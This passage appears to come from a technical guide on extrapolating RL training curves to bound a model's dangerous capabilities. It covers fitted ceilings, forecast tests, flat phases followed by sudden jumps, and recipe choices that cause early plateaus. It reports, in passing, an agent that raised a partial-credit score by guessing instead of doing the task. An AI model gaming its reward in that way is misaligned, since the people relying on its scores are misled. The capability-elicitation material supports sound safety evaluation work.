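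The ceiling is also more uncertain upward than downward. If the curve is held at 30% at the start and 40% at the end, lowering the ceiling from 45% to 42% changes the score at half the budget by 0.8 points, while raising it from 70% to 100% changes that score by only 0.2 points. The scores therefore make it much easier to rule out a ceiling just above the last checkpoint than a very high one, which is a problem for safety claims because they need an upper limit.

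Extending the run to twice the budget helps distinguish curves one and two, because they are then 3.4 points apart, nearly three times the error of a single score.

### The log-linear curve

When the scores can't determine a ceiling, some researchers fit a curve that doesn't have one:

R(C) = R_ref + b × log₂(C / C_ref)

Here R_ref is the score at a chosen reference compute C_ref, and b is the gain per doubling. The curve has only two parameters, its height and its slope, and a short run measures both well. Cheng and colleagues note that Meta reported log-linear gains in training scores for its Muse Spark model.

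No success rate can follow this curve forever. In the invented case, the curve would reach 100% after another 12 doublings, or about 4,000 times the evaluator's budget. A forecaster needs to estimate how soon the real curve will start to bend away from the fitted one.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* used the log-linear curve because only the runs of its smallest models were long enough to determine a ceiling. The researchers trained small models of four sizes on records of human chess games, then used RL on chess puzzles, giving a reward of 1 only if the model found every move. The log-linear curve is the tangent to a log-sigmoid curve at the reference point, and the paper warns against treating the fit as evidence that improvement is unbounded.

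The slope of a log-sigmoid curve is small at the start, largest at the midpoint, and small again near the ceiling, so a tangent's slope depends on where it touches the curve. On the easiest puzzles, the models with 200 million and 680 million parameters had low fitted slopes because they were already close to the maximum score. An evaluator who fits one line to a stretch that includes the bend toward the ceiling will probably forecast too high, because the average slope over that stretch is steeper than the slope at the end.

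In the chess experiments, the researchers also removed all the runs of one model size, refitted their formulas to the rest, and predicted the missing runs from model size and the amount of pre-training data. The typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 points when they removed one of the three smaller sizes, but 4.8 points when they removed the largest and had to predict results for a model larger than any in the remaining data.

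Cheng and colleagues offer a reason why the log-linear and log-sigmoid curves both fit so well. In their simplified model of training, a language model first picks a strategy for a problem and then carries it out, and RL makes it more likely to pick strategies that work. Late in training, the language model no longer gets better at carrying out a strategy, so its score depends only on the probability p of picking one that works. As p rises from a to b, either curve can match the average score with an error roughly proportional to (b − a)².

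The guarantee is loose for wide intervals. In one example, where p rises from 65% to 95%, the error is at most about 4.9 points for the log-sigmoid curve and 1.75 for the log-linear one. The derivation also assumes that training uses a single problem, unlike any real run.

The theorems don't cover forecasts beyond the interval. Cheng and colleagues point out that even within it, the best-fitting A may differ from the score at which the simplified model eventually settles. A close fit is therefore weak evidence for the fitted ceiling, even in a model of training where scores do level off.

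### Forecasts compared with later scores

Cheng and colleagues tested both curves on two runs of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open-weight model. One run trained on 48,000 mathematics problems, and the other added 5,000 coding problems. They fitted the curves to the scores up to step 200, continued training to step 350, and compared the forecasts with the new scores. By step 350, the runs had used nearly twice as many GPU-hours as at step 200.

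Up to step 200, the two curves were often nearly indistinguishable. On individual benchmarks, the log-sigmoid curve explained between 86% and 99% of the variation in the scores and the log-linear curve between 85% and 98%, so an evaluator at that point would have had little basis for choosing between them. After step 200, the curves separated. The mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear forecast. The run that included coding levelled off, so the log-linear forecast was increasingly too high and the log-sigmoid curve was more accurate for most benchmarks and for the average.

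The forecasts were reliable on the mathematics benchmarks and less reliable on coding and planning. The average over several benchmarks was easier to predict than any single one, partly because averaging reduces noise. A good forecast of an average score is therefore weak evidence about the particular tasks that matter for a safety claim.

The fitted ceilings were much less stable than the forecasts. At step 200, the mathematics run scored 87.4% on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, and its fitted ceiling was 100%, the highest value the fitting procedure allowed. The run with coding scored 88.3%, and its fitted ceiling was 90.4%. The mathematics run also had a fitted ceiling of 100% on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, where its score had risen only from 29.4% to 35.3%. The fit placed the midpoint of that curve at more than a million GPU-hours.

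The choice of axis also changed some ceilings. For the run with coding, the fitted ceiling on LiveCodeBench was 48.5% when compute was measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% when it was measured in steps. In these runs, the logarithm of GPU-hours rose almost linearly with the logarithm of steps, so changing the axis should hardly have affected the ceiling. The shift of about ten points suggests that the scores didn't determine the ceiling.

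These runs came from a single research group that chose its settings carefully. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts on a much wider collection of 682 public training runs, including 150 RL runs from more than 20 projects. A forecaster saw the first 20% of each run and predicted eight later points, the last of them at the end of the run, 2.3 doublings of run length past the visible part.

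The results use a skill score, which compares a forecaster's error with the error from repeating the last visible value:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's error / error from repeating the last value)

A skill of 0 means the forecast was no better than assuming the curve would stay flat, and 1 means it was perfect. The final figure uses the geometric mean of the error ratios over the runs.

On the RL runs, the best curve fitter's error was only 13% lower than that of a flat line (a skill of 0.13). The curve fitters included a power law, a weighted combination of standard curves, and neural networks trained to extrapolate learning curves. The same kind of method reached a skill of 0.62 on the smooth loss curves from pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, so the poor result on RL runs is due mostly to the RL curves themselves.

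The best language model, Claude Opus 5, had a skill of 0.43 on the RL runs when it also saw each run's settings, a description of the experiment and parts of the training code. Its skill was 0.33 without the description and code. Other language models did much worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored −0.15, which is worse than repeating the last value.

These figures probably understate what an evaluator could achieve with careful measurements, because most public logs record the training reward, which changes with the task mix and is noisier than a held-out success rate based on thousands of attempts. But even for smoother curves, 20% of a run is often too little. On a mixed subset of 100 runs, the best curve fitter's skill was −1.13 after 5% of the run, 0.18 after 10% and 0.48 after 20%.

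A forecast also assumes that the run will stay healthy, which a smooth rise so far doesn't guarantee. Zhao and colleagues compared 100 runs that later failed with 200 similar runs that didn't. When the failure was only 2% of the budget away, the best language models ranked a failing run as more likely to fail than a healthy one about three times in four, while the curve fitters did no better than chance. In a more realistic test, each monitor checked the runs as they progressed and was allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs. The best general monitor caught 41% of the failures. One simple threshold caught more, but it used the same quantity that had defined many of the failures.

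Information from other runs was more useful. Adding three complete loss curves from similar past runs cut the error of one language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by 39%. A curve-fitting network that used the same three runs and their settings did about as well, with skills of 0.82 and 0.80 respectively for the network and the language model. The experiment didn't cover RL rewards, but an evaluator who has already run the same recipe to a plateau on a similar model has good reason to start from that run's B, because a value for B considerably narrows the range of possible ceilings.

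### Why some extrapolations succeed

Other fits have predicted later scores well, including the one for Khatri and colleagues' 100,000 GPU-hour run. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) report another stable fit in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. They trained a model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every proof, while a second copy of the model invented easier practice problems. They fitted a log-sigmoid curve to the share of 3,323 training problems that the model had solved at least once.

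Removing the last 10%, 20% or 30% of the data barely changed the fitted ceiling, which fell by 1.6% in the most severe case. When the researchers dropped a random half of the points, the ceiling varied by 1.1%, and they treat smaller differences between methods with caution. They acknowledge that nobody can observe a true ceiling, and use the fits to supplement long runs.

Part of this stability comes from the metric, the share of problems ever solved. Each point includes all the problems counted in the one before, so the curve can't fall. It is therefore very smooth, and dropping half the points removes little information. The share also rises when an unchanged model gets more attempts. An evaluator's held-out success rate has neither property, so a fit to it will usually be less stable.

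The tests also cover only short distances. Removing the last 30% of a run tests a forecast over about half a doubling of the budget. Khatri and colleagues predicted one doubling ahead for their longest run and about one and a half for their larger model. These are all well short of the 3.3 doublings needed to forecast the score at ten times the budget.

The successful forecasts also began late on the curve, when little gain was left to predict, as with the longest runs by Khatri and colleagues. The runs by Cheng and colleagues follow the same pattern. Their run with coding levelled off as the log-sigmoid curve predicted. With compute measured in steps, the fits imply that this run had made 80% to 96% of its gain by step 200 on all five benchmarks. For the mathematics run, the same calculation gives 8% to 96%, depending on the benchmark.

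These shares come from the fitted ceilings, so they can't serve as independent evidence. In the invented case, the run has made 80% of its total gain under curve one and 40% under curve two. Before relying on a high share, an evaluator has to check that curves with higher ceilings fit clearly worse.

How far a curve can be trusted also depends on how performance is measured and which tasks are used. Cheng and colleagues point out that earlier successful extrapolations were tested on new problems of the same kind as the training set. Their own test also included other benchmarks and even other subjects, which makes extrapolation harder. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities are likely to face this harder case, with only a few tasks that differ from those used in training. Extrapolation is harder still for agents, because their episodes are long and expensive to repeat.

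Finally, the successful runs kept their recipe stable. Zhao and colleagues showed why this matters in a small pre-training experiment in which some runs froze part of the model after the visible 20%. Picking the run that was ahead at that point identified the eventual winner in 46% of pairs, which is about chance. Two language models that had read a description of the change got all 36 pairs right.

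### Checking an extrapolation

An evaluator should test whether the fitting method could have predicted the run's own later scores:

1. Decide how far ahead the forecast has to reach.
2. Remove the same distance from the end of the run, measured in doublings. For a forecast at twice the compute, remove the second half.
3. Fit the curve to the remaining scores and predict the ones removed.
4. Compare the error with the errors from repeating the last visible value and from extending a log-linear curve.

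The evaluator has to fix the split before looking at the results, because trying several splits will usually turn up one that works. Step 4 guards against an easy pass, since almost any method would have predicted a score that hardly changed in the second half.

The error is best reported in percentage points, because R², the share of variation explained, can be misleading over a short stretch. In the chess experiments, predicting each run from all the others gave a typical error of only 1.9 points but an average R² of −3.76. Some runs had barely moved, so even small errors were large relative to that movement.

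Passing this test supports a forecast over the distance tested, but not over three doublings. Testing a forecast over three doublings would mean fitting the curve to only the first eighth of the run.

The evaluator should also fit at least one curve that has no ceiling, because comparing two saturating curves, as recommended earlier, assumes that the score is about to level off. Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for supervised training in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit*. They fitted a power law and a saturating exponential to how many steps ahead their models had learned to search, and found that progress followed the saturating curve.

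For the log-sigmoid curve, a single best ceiling hides how many others would do nearly as well. The grid search by Khatri and colleagues already contains the missing information:

1. For each candidate ceiling, find the B and Cmid that give the smallest sum of squared errors.
2. Find the ceiling with the smallest sum overall.
3. Keep every ceiling whose sum exceeds that minimum by less than 3.84 × σ², where σ is the error of a single score.

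If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the ceilings kept in step 3 form an approximate 95% interval. In the invented case with eight attempts per task, the sums for ceilings of 45% and 70% would typically differ by about σ², so the interval would include both. If the interval extends to the highest ceiling in the grid, the evaluator should report that the run doesn't determine the ceiling.

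This interval is too narrow if the errors at neighbouring checkpoints are correlated. Near the end of a run, several low scores in a row look just like the curve bending towards a ceiling, and a bootstrap that treats every score as independent will rarely produce such a dip. The evaluator can build the correlation into the simulation:

1. Fit a curve and calculate the residuals, the distances between the scores and the curve.
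2. Estimate the standard deviation σ of the residuals and the correlation ρ between neighbouring ones.
3. Simulate new errors in order. Each error is ρ times the previous one plus fresh random noise with standard deviation σ × √(1 − ρ²).
4. Add the errors to the fitted curve, refit every kind of curve to the simulated scores, and record each forecast at the stated budget.
5. Repeat this about a thousand times and take the middle 90% of the forecasts for each kind of curve.

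An estimate of ρ from ten checkpoints will be poor, and it will tend to be too low because the fitted curve absorbs part of any slow drift. It is safer to repeat the procedure with a few values of ρ, such as 0, 0.5 and 0.8, and use the widest interval. Because the simulation starts from one assumed curve, the evaluator should also run the simulation from the other curves that fit the scores.

If the claim extends to similar tasks that weren't tested, the evaluator can also resample the tasks, and the seeds if there are several, as described earlier. Each task's results from all checkpoints should stay together so that every refit uses a complete curve.

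An evaluator should report a range of scores at a stated budget and the curves that produced it. In the invented example, the four curves give 43% to 47% at twice the evaluator's compute and 45% to 66% at ten times, before allowing for noise. If the danger threshold were 50%, the evaluator could probably argue that an adversary with twice the compute would stay below it using the same recipe. The run doesn't show whether an adversary with ten times the compute would also stay below it, and reporting only the best-fitting curve's ceiling of 45% would have hidden that uncertainty.

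## Can a flat reward curve come before a jump?

A fitted curve extends a trend already visible in the scores, but in some RL runs the scores show no trend for hundreds of steps before the model abruptly learns most of the task. This mostly happens on tasks that the model almost never solves at first. Evaluators who hope to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability often work with such tasks.

### Why learning starts slowly on hard tasks

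GRPO learns only from mixed groups, those with both successes and failures. If a model solves a task with probability p and makes G independent attempts, the probability of a mixed group is:

P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The two subtracted terms are the chances that every attempt succeeds and that every attempt fails. The table uses groups of 16 attempts. Its last column is for a training step with 48 tasks, or 768 episodes.

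| Success rate p | Mixed groups | Successes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 77 |
| 1% | 15% | 7.7 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.77 |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.08 |

When p is small, the probability of a mixed group is roughly G × p, so a task with a tenth of the success rate produces about a tenth as many mixed groups. At p = 0.01%, the model succeeds about once every 13 steps and learns nothing from the steps in between.

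A toy model shows how this can lead to a long flat stretch and then a jump. Suppose that success depends on picking the right strategy, and that one adjustable number z sets the probability of picking it, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Basic policy-gradient training raises z at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), and each small increase in z raises p by p(1 − p) times that increase. With a learning rate η, this gives:

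rate of change of p = η × p² × (1 − p)²

If training starts at p = 0.1%, reaching 1% takes about 88% of the time needed to reach 90%. Getting from 1% to 50% takes another 11% of that time, and getting from 50% to 90% takes about 1%.

Suppose an evaluator tests this curve for a plateau just as the success rate reaches 1%. The last doubling of steps added only 0.8 points, so with enough attempts, an equivalence test with a limit of 2 points per doubling would correctly show a plateau. But the success rate reaches 90% after only 13% more steps, a much larger rise than the last doubling would suggest. Real networks are far more complicated, and GRPO's scaling of the advantages would change the exact times, but learning from rare successes still speeds up as they become more common.

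### What zero successes can prove

A model can fail every attempt at a task and still have a small chance of success, though evaluators often describe such a task as beyond the model. If the true success rate is p, the chance of N failures in a row is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/N. After 10,000 straight failures, the success rate could still be about 0.03%.

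RL training runs far more episodes than most tests do. At 768 episodes per step, even a model with a success rate of 0.03% would succeed about once every four steps, or about 230 times in 1,000 steps.

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) selected real mathematics problems that the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. The upper limit on its success rate for each problem was therefore about 2.3%. When they tested the model again on the whole set, its average success rate was 0.57%. A model with a 0.57% chance of solving a problem would fail all 128 attempts almost half the time. Ordinary RL on these problems raised the average to 13.55%. That rate was measured on the training problems, so it doesn't show how well the gains transfer, but the model could clearly learn to solve some of them.

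If each task in a set gets the same number of attempts, the 3/N limit applies to the average success rate across the tasks. When a model fails all 100 attempts at each of 100 tasks, its average success rate is probably below 0.03%, but its rate on any single task could be as high as 3%. This matters if success at one task would be enough for an attacker.

A tight limit on output length can also produce false zeros, because it cuts off attempts that would have succeeded. Qu and colleagues therefore allowed attempts of up to 32,000 tokens when selecting their problems. They found that problems that looked hard only because of truncation were often easy to train on, since the model learned to shorten its reasoning.

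If the reward is purely pass or fail and every attempt fails, the model doesn't change, so the whole run is one large sample from the starting model. A thousand steps without a success, at 768 episodes each, would put the average success rate below about 4 in a million. Continuing the run can then help only if an attempt eventually succeeds by chance, and an evaluator can use that limit to estimate how likely that is. This reasoning doesn't hold if the recipe has other terms that change the weights, such as a penalty for long answers.

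### A jump after 450 flat steps

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report the clearest published jumps in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They call the effect grokking, a term first used for small networks that memorised their training data and only much later began to generalise. Their benchmark, DELTA, consists of families of programming problems generated from templates, so every problem in a family requires much the same skill.

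One group of families, Manufactoria, is based on a 2010 puzzle game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for it, so models could not have seen solutions before. In the HAS family, the program has to accept tapes that contain a particular colour pattern. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these problems with 128 attempts.

Sun and colleagues first trained the model using GRPO with a reward of 1 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise, and the reward curve stayed flat. They then rewarded the share of tests passed, which gave the model something to learn from, but this reward levelled off after about 100 steps with the share of fully correct programs still below 0.01%.

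Combining the two rewards worked:

1. Train on the share of tests passed, as a warm-up.
2. Switch to the pass-or-fail reward and continue from the warmed-up checkpoint.
3. Keep going through a long flat phase. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct.
4. The success rate then rose abruptly, and the final model solved essentially the whole family.

An evaluator who stopped at step 400 of the second stage would have reported a score near zero for a model that could reach nearly 100%. A run of 1,000 steps took 16 GPUs about three days, so the 450 steps of the flat phase took roughly 520 GPU-hours, far less than the adversary's budget in the earlier example.

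The effect also appeared on the same family of problems with Nemotron-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model from another developer. On BouncingSim, in which a model writes programs that simulate bouncing balls, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's success rate on the training problems stayed near zero until about step 200 and then jumped to 0.7. That run needed no warm-up because the model could already solve some of the easier problems before the run began.

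Sun and colleagues tried to shorten the flat phase on HAS. When they added up to three of the model's recent successful attempts to later groups on the same problem, the jump came earlier, but the model then converged more slowly. The jump again came earlier when they let the model see which tests it had failed and continue its answer, but training became less stable.

In one run on another Manufactoria family, REGEX, the success rate jumped and levelled off, then collapsed as training continued. An evaluator who scored only the last checkpoint would have missed the ability, this time because training ran too long.

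These results show that a jump can follow hundreds of flat steps, but not how long an evaluator should wait for one. The published settings use the same random seed for every run. Since the first few successes depend partly on luck, the 450-step figure could vary a lot between seeds.

### When do gaps in difficulty cause plateaus?

Most training sets mix easy and hard tasks, so the model always has something to learn from. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses when progress on easier tasks carries over to harder ones. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check.) In the paper's mathematical model, a problem is a chain of L steps, each of which changes a state, and the reward is 1 only if the final state is right. Difficulty depends only on L. The training set contains equal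 shares of problems of several lengths, and each length is R times the previous one.

The main theorem covers large gaps, where R grows with the number of possible states, d. It measures the plateau from when the model solves 99% of problems of one length to when it solves 1% of problems of the next. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

plateau length ≈ (L_max / η) × d^(C − 1)

L_max is the longest problem length and η is the learning rate. C is a constant that reflects how sharply the pre-trained network separates the right next state from wrong ones. Once the next length, L_next, passes 1%, it reaches 99% in at most about (L_max / η) × L_next steps. When d is large, this rise is far shorter than the plateau, so it looks like a jump on the curve.

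For a moderate fixed R, a second theorem gives a shorter limit:

plateau length ≤ (L_max / η) × d^(RC / (C + R) − 1)

With C = 6 and R = 3, for instance, the exponent drops from 5 to 1. Huang and colleagues call this smoother case a relay.

The difference comes from the size of the updates. Let Δ measure how reliably the model takes a single step, with 1 being perfect. The update from problems of length L is proportional to Δ^L × (1 − Δ), which is tiny for long problems while single steps are still unreliable, and tiny for short problems once single steps are nearly perfect. The longer problems start to contribute before the shorter ones stop if the lengths are close together, but if they are far apart, there is a period when neither contributes much. The model still improves at single steps then, but so slowly that performance on the longer problems takes a long time to improve.

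Throughout such a plateau, the success rate is above 99% on the short problems and below 1% on the long ones. An evaluator who split the score by difficulty would therefore see two flat curves, even though the model is about to improve on the harder problems.

The theorems rest on strong assumptions:

- The model is a one-layer transformer. Its frozen pre-trained part already performs single steps almost perfectly, and training only has to teach it which step comes next.
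- It starts with no preference about which step to take.
- Taking the steps in the wrong order almost never leads to the right answer by accident.
- The number of states tends to infinity, and the number of positions in a problem grows with it at a set rate.
- Training follows the exact average update instead of an estimate from sampled episodes.

The last assumption probably makes the theory too optimistic. In the theory, tiny updates add up reliably, but a real GRPO run gets no learning signal from a group in which every attempt succeeds. If a model solves the short problems 99.99% of the time, only about 0.16% of groups of 16 contain a failure. Progress through the plateau would then depend on these rare groups, and a real run might stall where the theory predicts a delayed jump.

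Huang and colleagues first tested the predictions on a small network like the one in the theory. With problem lengths of 5, 15 and 45, the network progressed from shorter to longer problems with only short plateaus. With lengths of 5 and 35, its success on the longer problems stayed near zero throughout.

They then trained two Qwen models to multiply whole numbers, using the number of digits to measure difficulty. The 1.5-billion-parameter model passed 90% within 100 steps when trained only on three-digit or four-digit numbers, but stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps when trained only on five-digit numbers. They also trained both models on mixed lengths. The smaller model got either every length from 3 to 9 digits or only 3, 6 and 9, and the 4-billion-parameter model got either 4, 6 and 10 digits or 4, 10 and 18. With the smaller gaps between lengths, success spread step by step from easier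 to harder lengths. With the larger gaps, the middle length had a long plateau and the hardest stayed at zero to the end.

The experiments support the claim that gaps in difficulty cause plateaus. They are weaker evidence that the plateaus end, since the hardest problems never improved in the large-gap runs. Each evaluation also used only 200 problems per length, with one attempt per problem, so a score of zero is compatible with a true success rate of 1.5%, which is above the theory's 1% threshold for visible progress.

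### Will the flat phase end?

No measurement can rule out a later jump, but an evaluator can use some to check whether a run is making progress that the reward curve doesn't show, or whether it would improve under a different setup.

A rise in the success rate from 0.1% to 0.2% is too small to see on an ordinary graph, but in the toy model it means that about half the wait is over. An 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level requires around 19,000 attempts at each of two checkpoints. That is too many for most agent evaluations, but 25 training steps of 768 episodes each already produce about that number. If the task mix hasn't changed, an evaluator can count the successes on the hardest tasks in the training log and plot them on a logarithmic vertical axis. A count that keeps doubling is a strong reason to continue training. If the count doesn't rise over several hundred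 steps, a jump is less likely to come soon, although the first success may not have happened yet.

When Qu and colleagues trained a model on a single hard problem, it often received no reward until one lucky success and then learned the problem quickly, so no earlier trend in the reward curve would have predicted the jump.

A partial-progress measure, such as the share of tests passed or the number of milestones reached, gives credit for incomplete success. It can reveal learning that a pass-or-fail score hides, but it doesn't reliably predict a jump. During Sun and colleagues' warm-up on HAS, the share of tests passed rose a little and levelled off while full success stayed at zero, and full success rose only later. The warm-up produced the same pattern on PREPEND, a harder Manufactoria family, but full success never left zero there.

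Partial credit can also reward the wrong behaviour. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from RL training, describes an agent whose training had stalled. A partial-credit score kept the updates going, but the agent raised that score by guessing better instead of searching better. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), by contrast, the average episode reward on a multi-turn coding task rose by 0.331 while a measure of step quality fell by 0.097, so an evaluator who watched only the steps would have thought the agent was getting worse.

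Partial credit may not exist when a task is hard enough. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. They tried four methods, two of which score each intermediate step by how much it raises the chance of finishing correctly. Since no continuation finished correctly, every step scored zero. All four methods stayed at zero, even though the two step-scoring methods ran about five times longer than the others.

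**Easier versions of the task.** When Prakash and Buvanesh trained the same model on a mix in which half the problems were smaller graphs, with five branches of five nodes, its success on the original graph task rose to about 85%. Training on the smaller graphs alone raised it to about 65%. Longer training had not helped but changing the data did, so the flat curve reflected the training setup rather than a limit of the model.

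But the easier tasks have to teach the right skill. Graphs with two branches, or with branches of two nodes, were too easy. The model learned to solve them by shortcuts that fail on the larger graph, and the training reward levelled off at 0.5, with half the problems solved and the other half at zero. Tasks of similar difficulty can also differ in how much they help. Sun and colleagues trained a model on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty before moving to HAS. The family about matching colour patterns led to near-complete success, and the one about reading colours as numbers led to almost none.

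Adding easier tasks can even reduce success on the hard ones. When Qu and colleagues added 256 easier mathematics problems to their hard set, success on the hard problems after training fell from 13.55% to 8.22%, and with 1,000 easier problems it fell to 2.24%. The success rate on AIME 2025, a competition benchmark, rose from 49.58% to 61.88%, so the benchmark curve would not have shown the decline. They attribute the decline to interference, in which training favours tasks that already earn rewards. In a test with only two problems, an unrelated easy problem slowed learning of the hard one considerably, while a closely related one sped it up slightly. This may explain why the graph experiments had a different result, since their smaller problems needed the same procedure as the large one.

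The flat phase is more likely to end if the model masters closely related, slightly easier tasks and is still improving. If the hard tasks are much harder than the ones it masters, adding tasks of intermediate difficulty and starting another run will usually be more informative than extending the first.

The evaluator can also train the model on demonstrations of how to solve some of the tasks, then restart RL. This tests whether the original run stayed flat only because the model hadn't found a solution. In Huang and colleagues' theory, supervised training gets past the flat region because it gives feedback on every step.

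The form of the demonstrations matters. When Qu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on complete human-written solutions, its success rate on the hard problems was only 2.0%, and running RL afterwards made virtually no more problems solvable than RL alone. They got better results by giving the model the opening of a human solution as a hint in half of the training prompts and asking it to continue. After this training, it solved 15.5% of the hard problems without any hint. With 16 attempts at each problem, it solved 42.5%, compared with 32.9% for ordinary RL.

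A successful fresh start therefore shows that the first run stopped short of what the model could do. A failed one is much weaker evidence that the first run had reached the model's limit, because the demonstrations may have been in the wrong style.

Sometimes the model lacks the foundation it needs to improve. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied the same 500-step RL run to versions of the OLMo-2 model saved at different points in pre-training. Early versions improved little and later ones much more. The amount of pre-training needed also depended on the task. After 462 billion tokens of pre-training, RL brought the model to 97.5% on a lookup task but only 8.5% on synthetic grade-school mathematics problems. However, 500 steps are too few to rule out a late jump for the early versions.

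### How common are jumps on realistic tasks?

Nobody seems to have measured this. The documented jumps come mainly from puzzles, simulations and arithmetic, which researchers chose because all the problems in a family need the same skill. Once a model discovers that skill, it can solve nearly all of those problems at once. A realistic benchmark needs many different skills, so sudden gains on single tasks can average out to a smooth curve, as they did in *EdgeBench*. Qu and colleagues' model suddenly began to solve single mathematics problems, which suggests that jumps may be common on individual tasks and hidden in averages.

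Many realistic agent runs also start well above zero. In *T1* (2026), an agent that works in a command-line terminal solved 49.4% of the held-out tasks before RL and 56.2% at the first evaluation, after ten steps. Because the agent already succeeded often and the reward gave partial credit, the run had no flat phase before it improved. It is therefore weak evidence about a model that starts at zero.

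Published results are also a biased sample, because researchers tend to stop runs that earn no reward and may never report them. Nobody knows how many of those flat runs would eventually have jumped. Sun and colleagues point out that large mixed training sets make late jumps harder to find, because the model trains on each hard problem too rarely. They recommend grouping the problems that a model initially fails completely and tracking that group separately.

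The largest gap in the evidence is about agents that act over many turns on realistic tasks. None of these studies shows such an agent's reward staying near zero for hundreds of steps and then jumping, but they also don't include enough long, unrewarded training runs on agents to rule it out.

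## Which training choices make a run level off early?

A run can also improve steadily and then level off well below what the same model could reach. Even an evaluator who measures this plateau with many tasks, many attempts and several seeds may learn mostly about the training recipe rather than the model's limit. The cause often shows up in the training logs, and the evaluator can usually test it by changing one setting and resuming from a checkpoint.

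### Settings that moved the fitted ceiling

The best evidence comes from the comparisons Khatri and colleagues made while developing ScaleRL. They began with a recipe close to GRPO and changed one setting at a time.

Rounding had one of the largest effects. RL systems often use one program to generate episodes quickly and another to compute the updates, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, values near 20 are 0.125 apart, so rounding a token's raw score can shift its probability by about 6%. The updates depend on the ratio between the two programs' probabilities, so these errors distort them. When Khatri and colleagues computed the final layer with 32-bit numbers in both programs, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

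The loss function, which turns advantages into updates, also affected the ceiling. In GRPO and its variant DAPO, a token from a successful attempt stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by more than a set factor. CISPO limits each token's weight but lets every token keep contributing, and GSPO compares the probabilities of whole answers. Both had substantially higher ceilings than DAPO. Loosening DAPO's upper limit on the probability increase raised its ceiling at first, but loosening the limit further lowered it.

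A larger batch raised the ceiling too, from 0.610 with 768 episodes per step to 0.645 with 2,048. The difference exceeds the 0.02 margin from repeated runs, but the larger batch learned much more slowly. If the model solved between 20% and 40% of the problems before RL, the fitted curves cross between 30,000 and 45,000 GPU-hours. At 16,000 GPU-hours, the larger batch would still be 4 to 11 points behind, so an evaluator whose claim covers only that budget should prefer the smaller batch despite its lower ceiling.

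Other choices, such as how the algorithm averages the loss over tokens and scales the advantages, mostly changed the speed of learning. With the total batch size fixed, varying the number of attempts per task from 8 to 32 left the curves almost unchanged. The effect of how far episodes may lag behind the current model is less clear. The abstract lists this choice among those that mainly affect efficiency, but according to an appendix, it also shifts the ceiling.

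The effect of a setting depends on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues reversed seven of ScaleRL's choices one at a time, every fitted ceiling stayed within the margin. Even the 32-bit calculation made little difference in that test, although it helped again on the larger Llama 4 Scout model. So an evaluator can't dismiss a setting because it had no effect in someone else's recipe.

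The early comparisons also used short runs, which often can't determine a ceiling. The fitted value of 0.52 may partly reflect a slow or unstable start. It is safer to conclude only that the 16-bit recipe performed worse over the range tested, since it might have passed 0.52 with longer training.

### Attempts that hit the length limit

An attempt that reaches the length limit before giving an answer usually counts as a failure. With a batch size of 768, Khatri and colleagues found that training typically became unstable once 10–15% of attempts were cut off, and performance didn't recover without intervention. Their original recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when the share of cut-off attempts passed 10%. In ScaleRL runs on the 8-billion-parameter model, that share stayed below 5% for over 90% of training. With a larger batch, training stayed stable despite occasional peaks of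 about 7%, probably because each step still had enough usable attempts.

Truncation can also hide improvement before anything breaks. If truncated attempts always fail:

success rate = (1 − truncated share) × success rate among finished attempts

Suppose the share of truncated attempts rises from 4% to 12% while the success rate among finished attempts rises from 41.25% to 45%. The overall success rate is 39.6% both times. The model may have become better at the tasks while using more text, or the harder tasks may now be truncated more often, leaving easier ones among the finished attempts. The evaluator can find out by testing both checkpoints with a higher length limit, which requires no further training.

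A higher length limit doesn't help if the extra text is useless. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA's report on prolonged training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, describes a run in which answers suddenly got longer, mainly because the model repeated them and failed to stop. The researchers penalised answers that didn't end properly, and the length fell modestly. The quickest way to distinguish unfinished work from repetition is to read a sample of truncated attempts.

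### Loss of output diversity

RL makes a model repeat what has worked, so its attempts become more alike. Researchers measure this with policy entropy, the average uncertainty over the next token:

H = −Σ p × ln p

Entropy is a sum over all possible next tokens. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, while a 99-to-1 choice has an entropy of 0.06. Entropy collapse is a steep early fall in entropy towards zero. After it, the attempts in a group are nearly identical and tend to succeed or fail together, so GRPO has little to learn from.

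Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that performance R followed entropy closely in runs without any measure to preserve it:

R = −a × e^H + b

Here a and b are fitted constants. When the entropy H reaches zero, the predicted ceiling is b − a. According to Leon Ericsson's blog summary of the paper (2025), the experiments covered eleven models and three RL algorithms. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain. The two percentages should be close because e^H is roughly 1 + H when H is small, which makes the relation almost linear.

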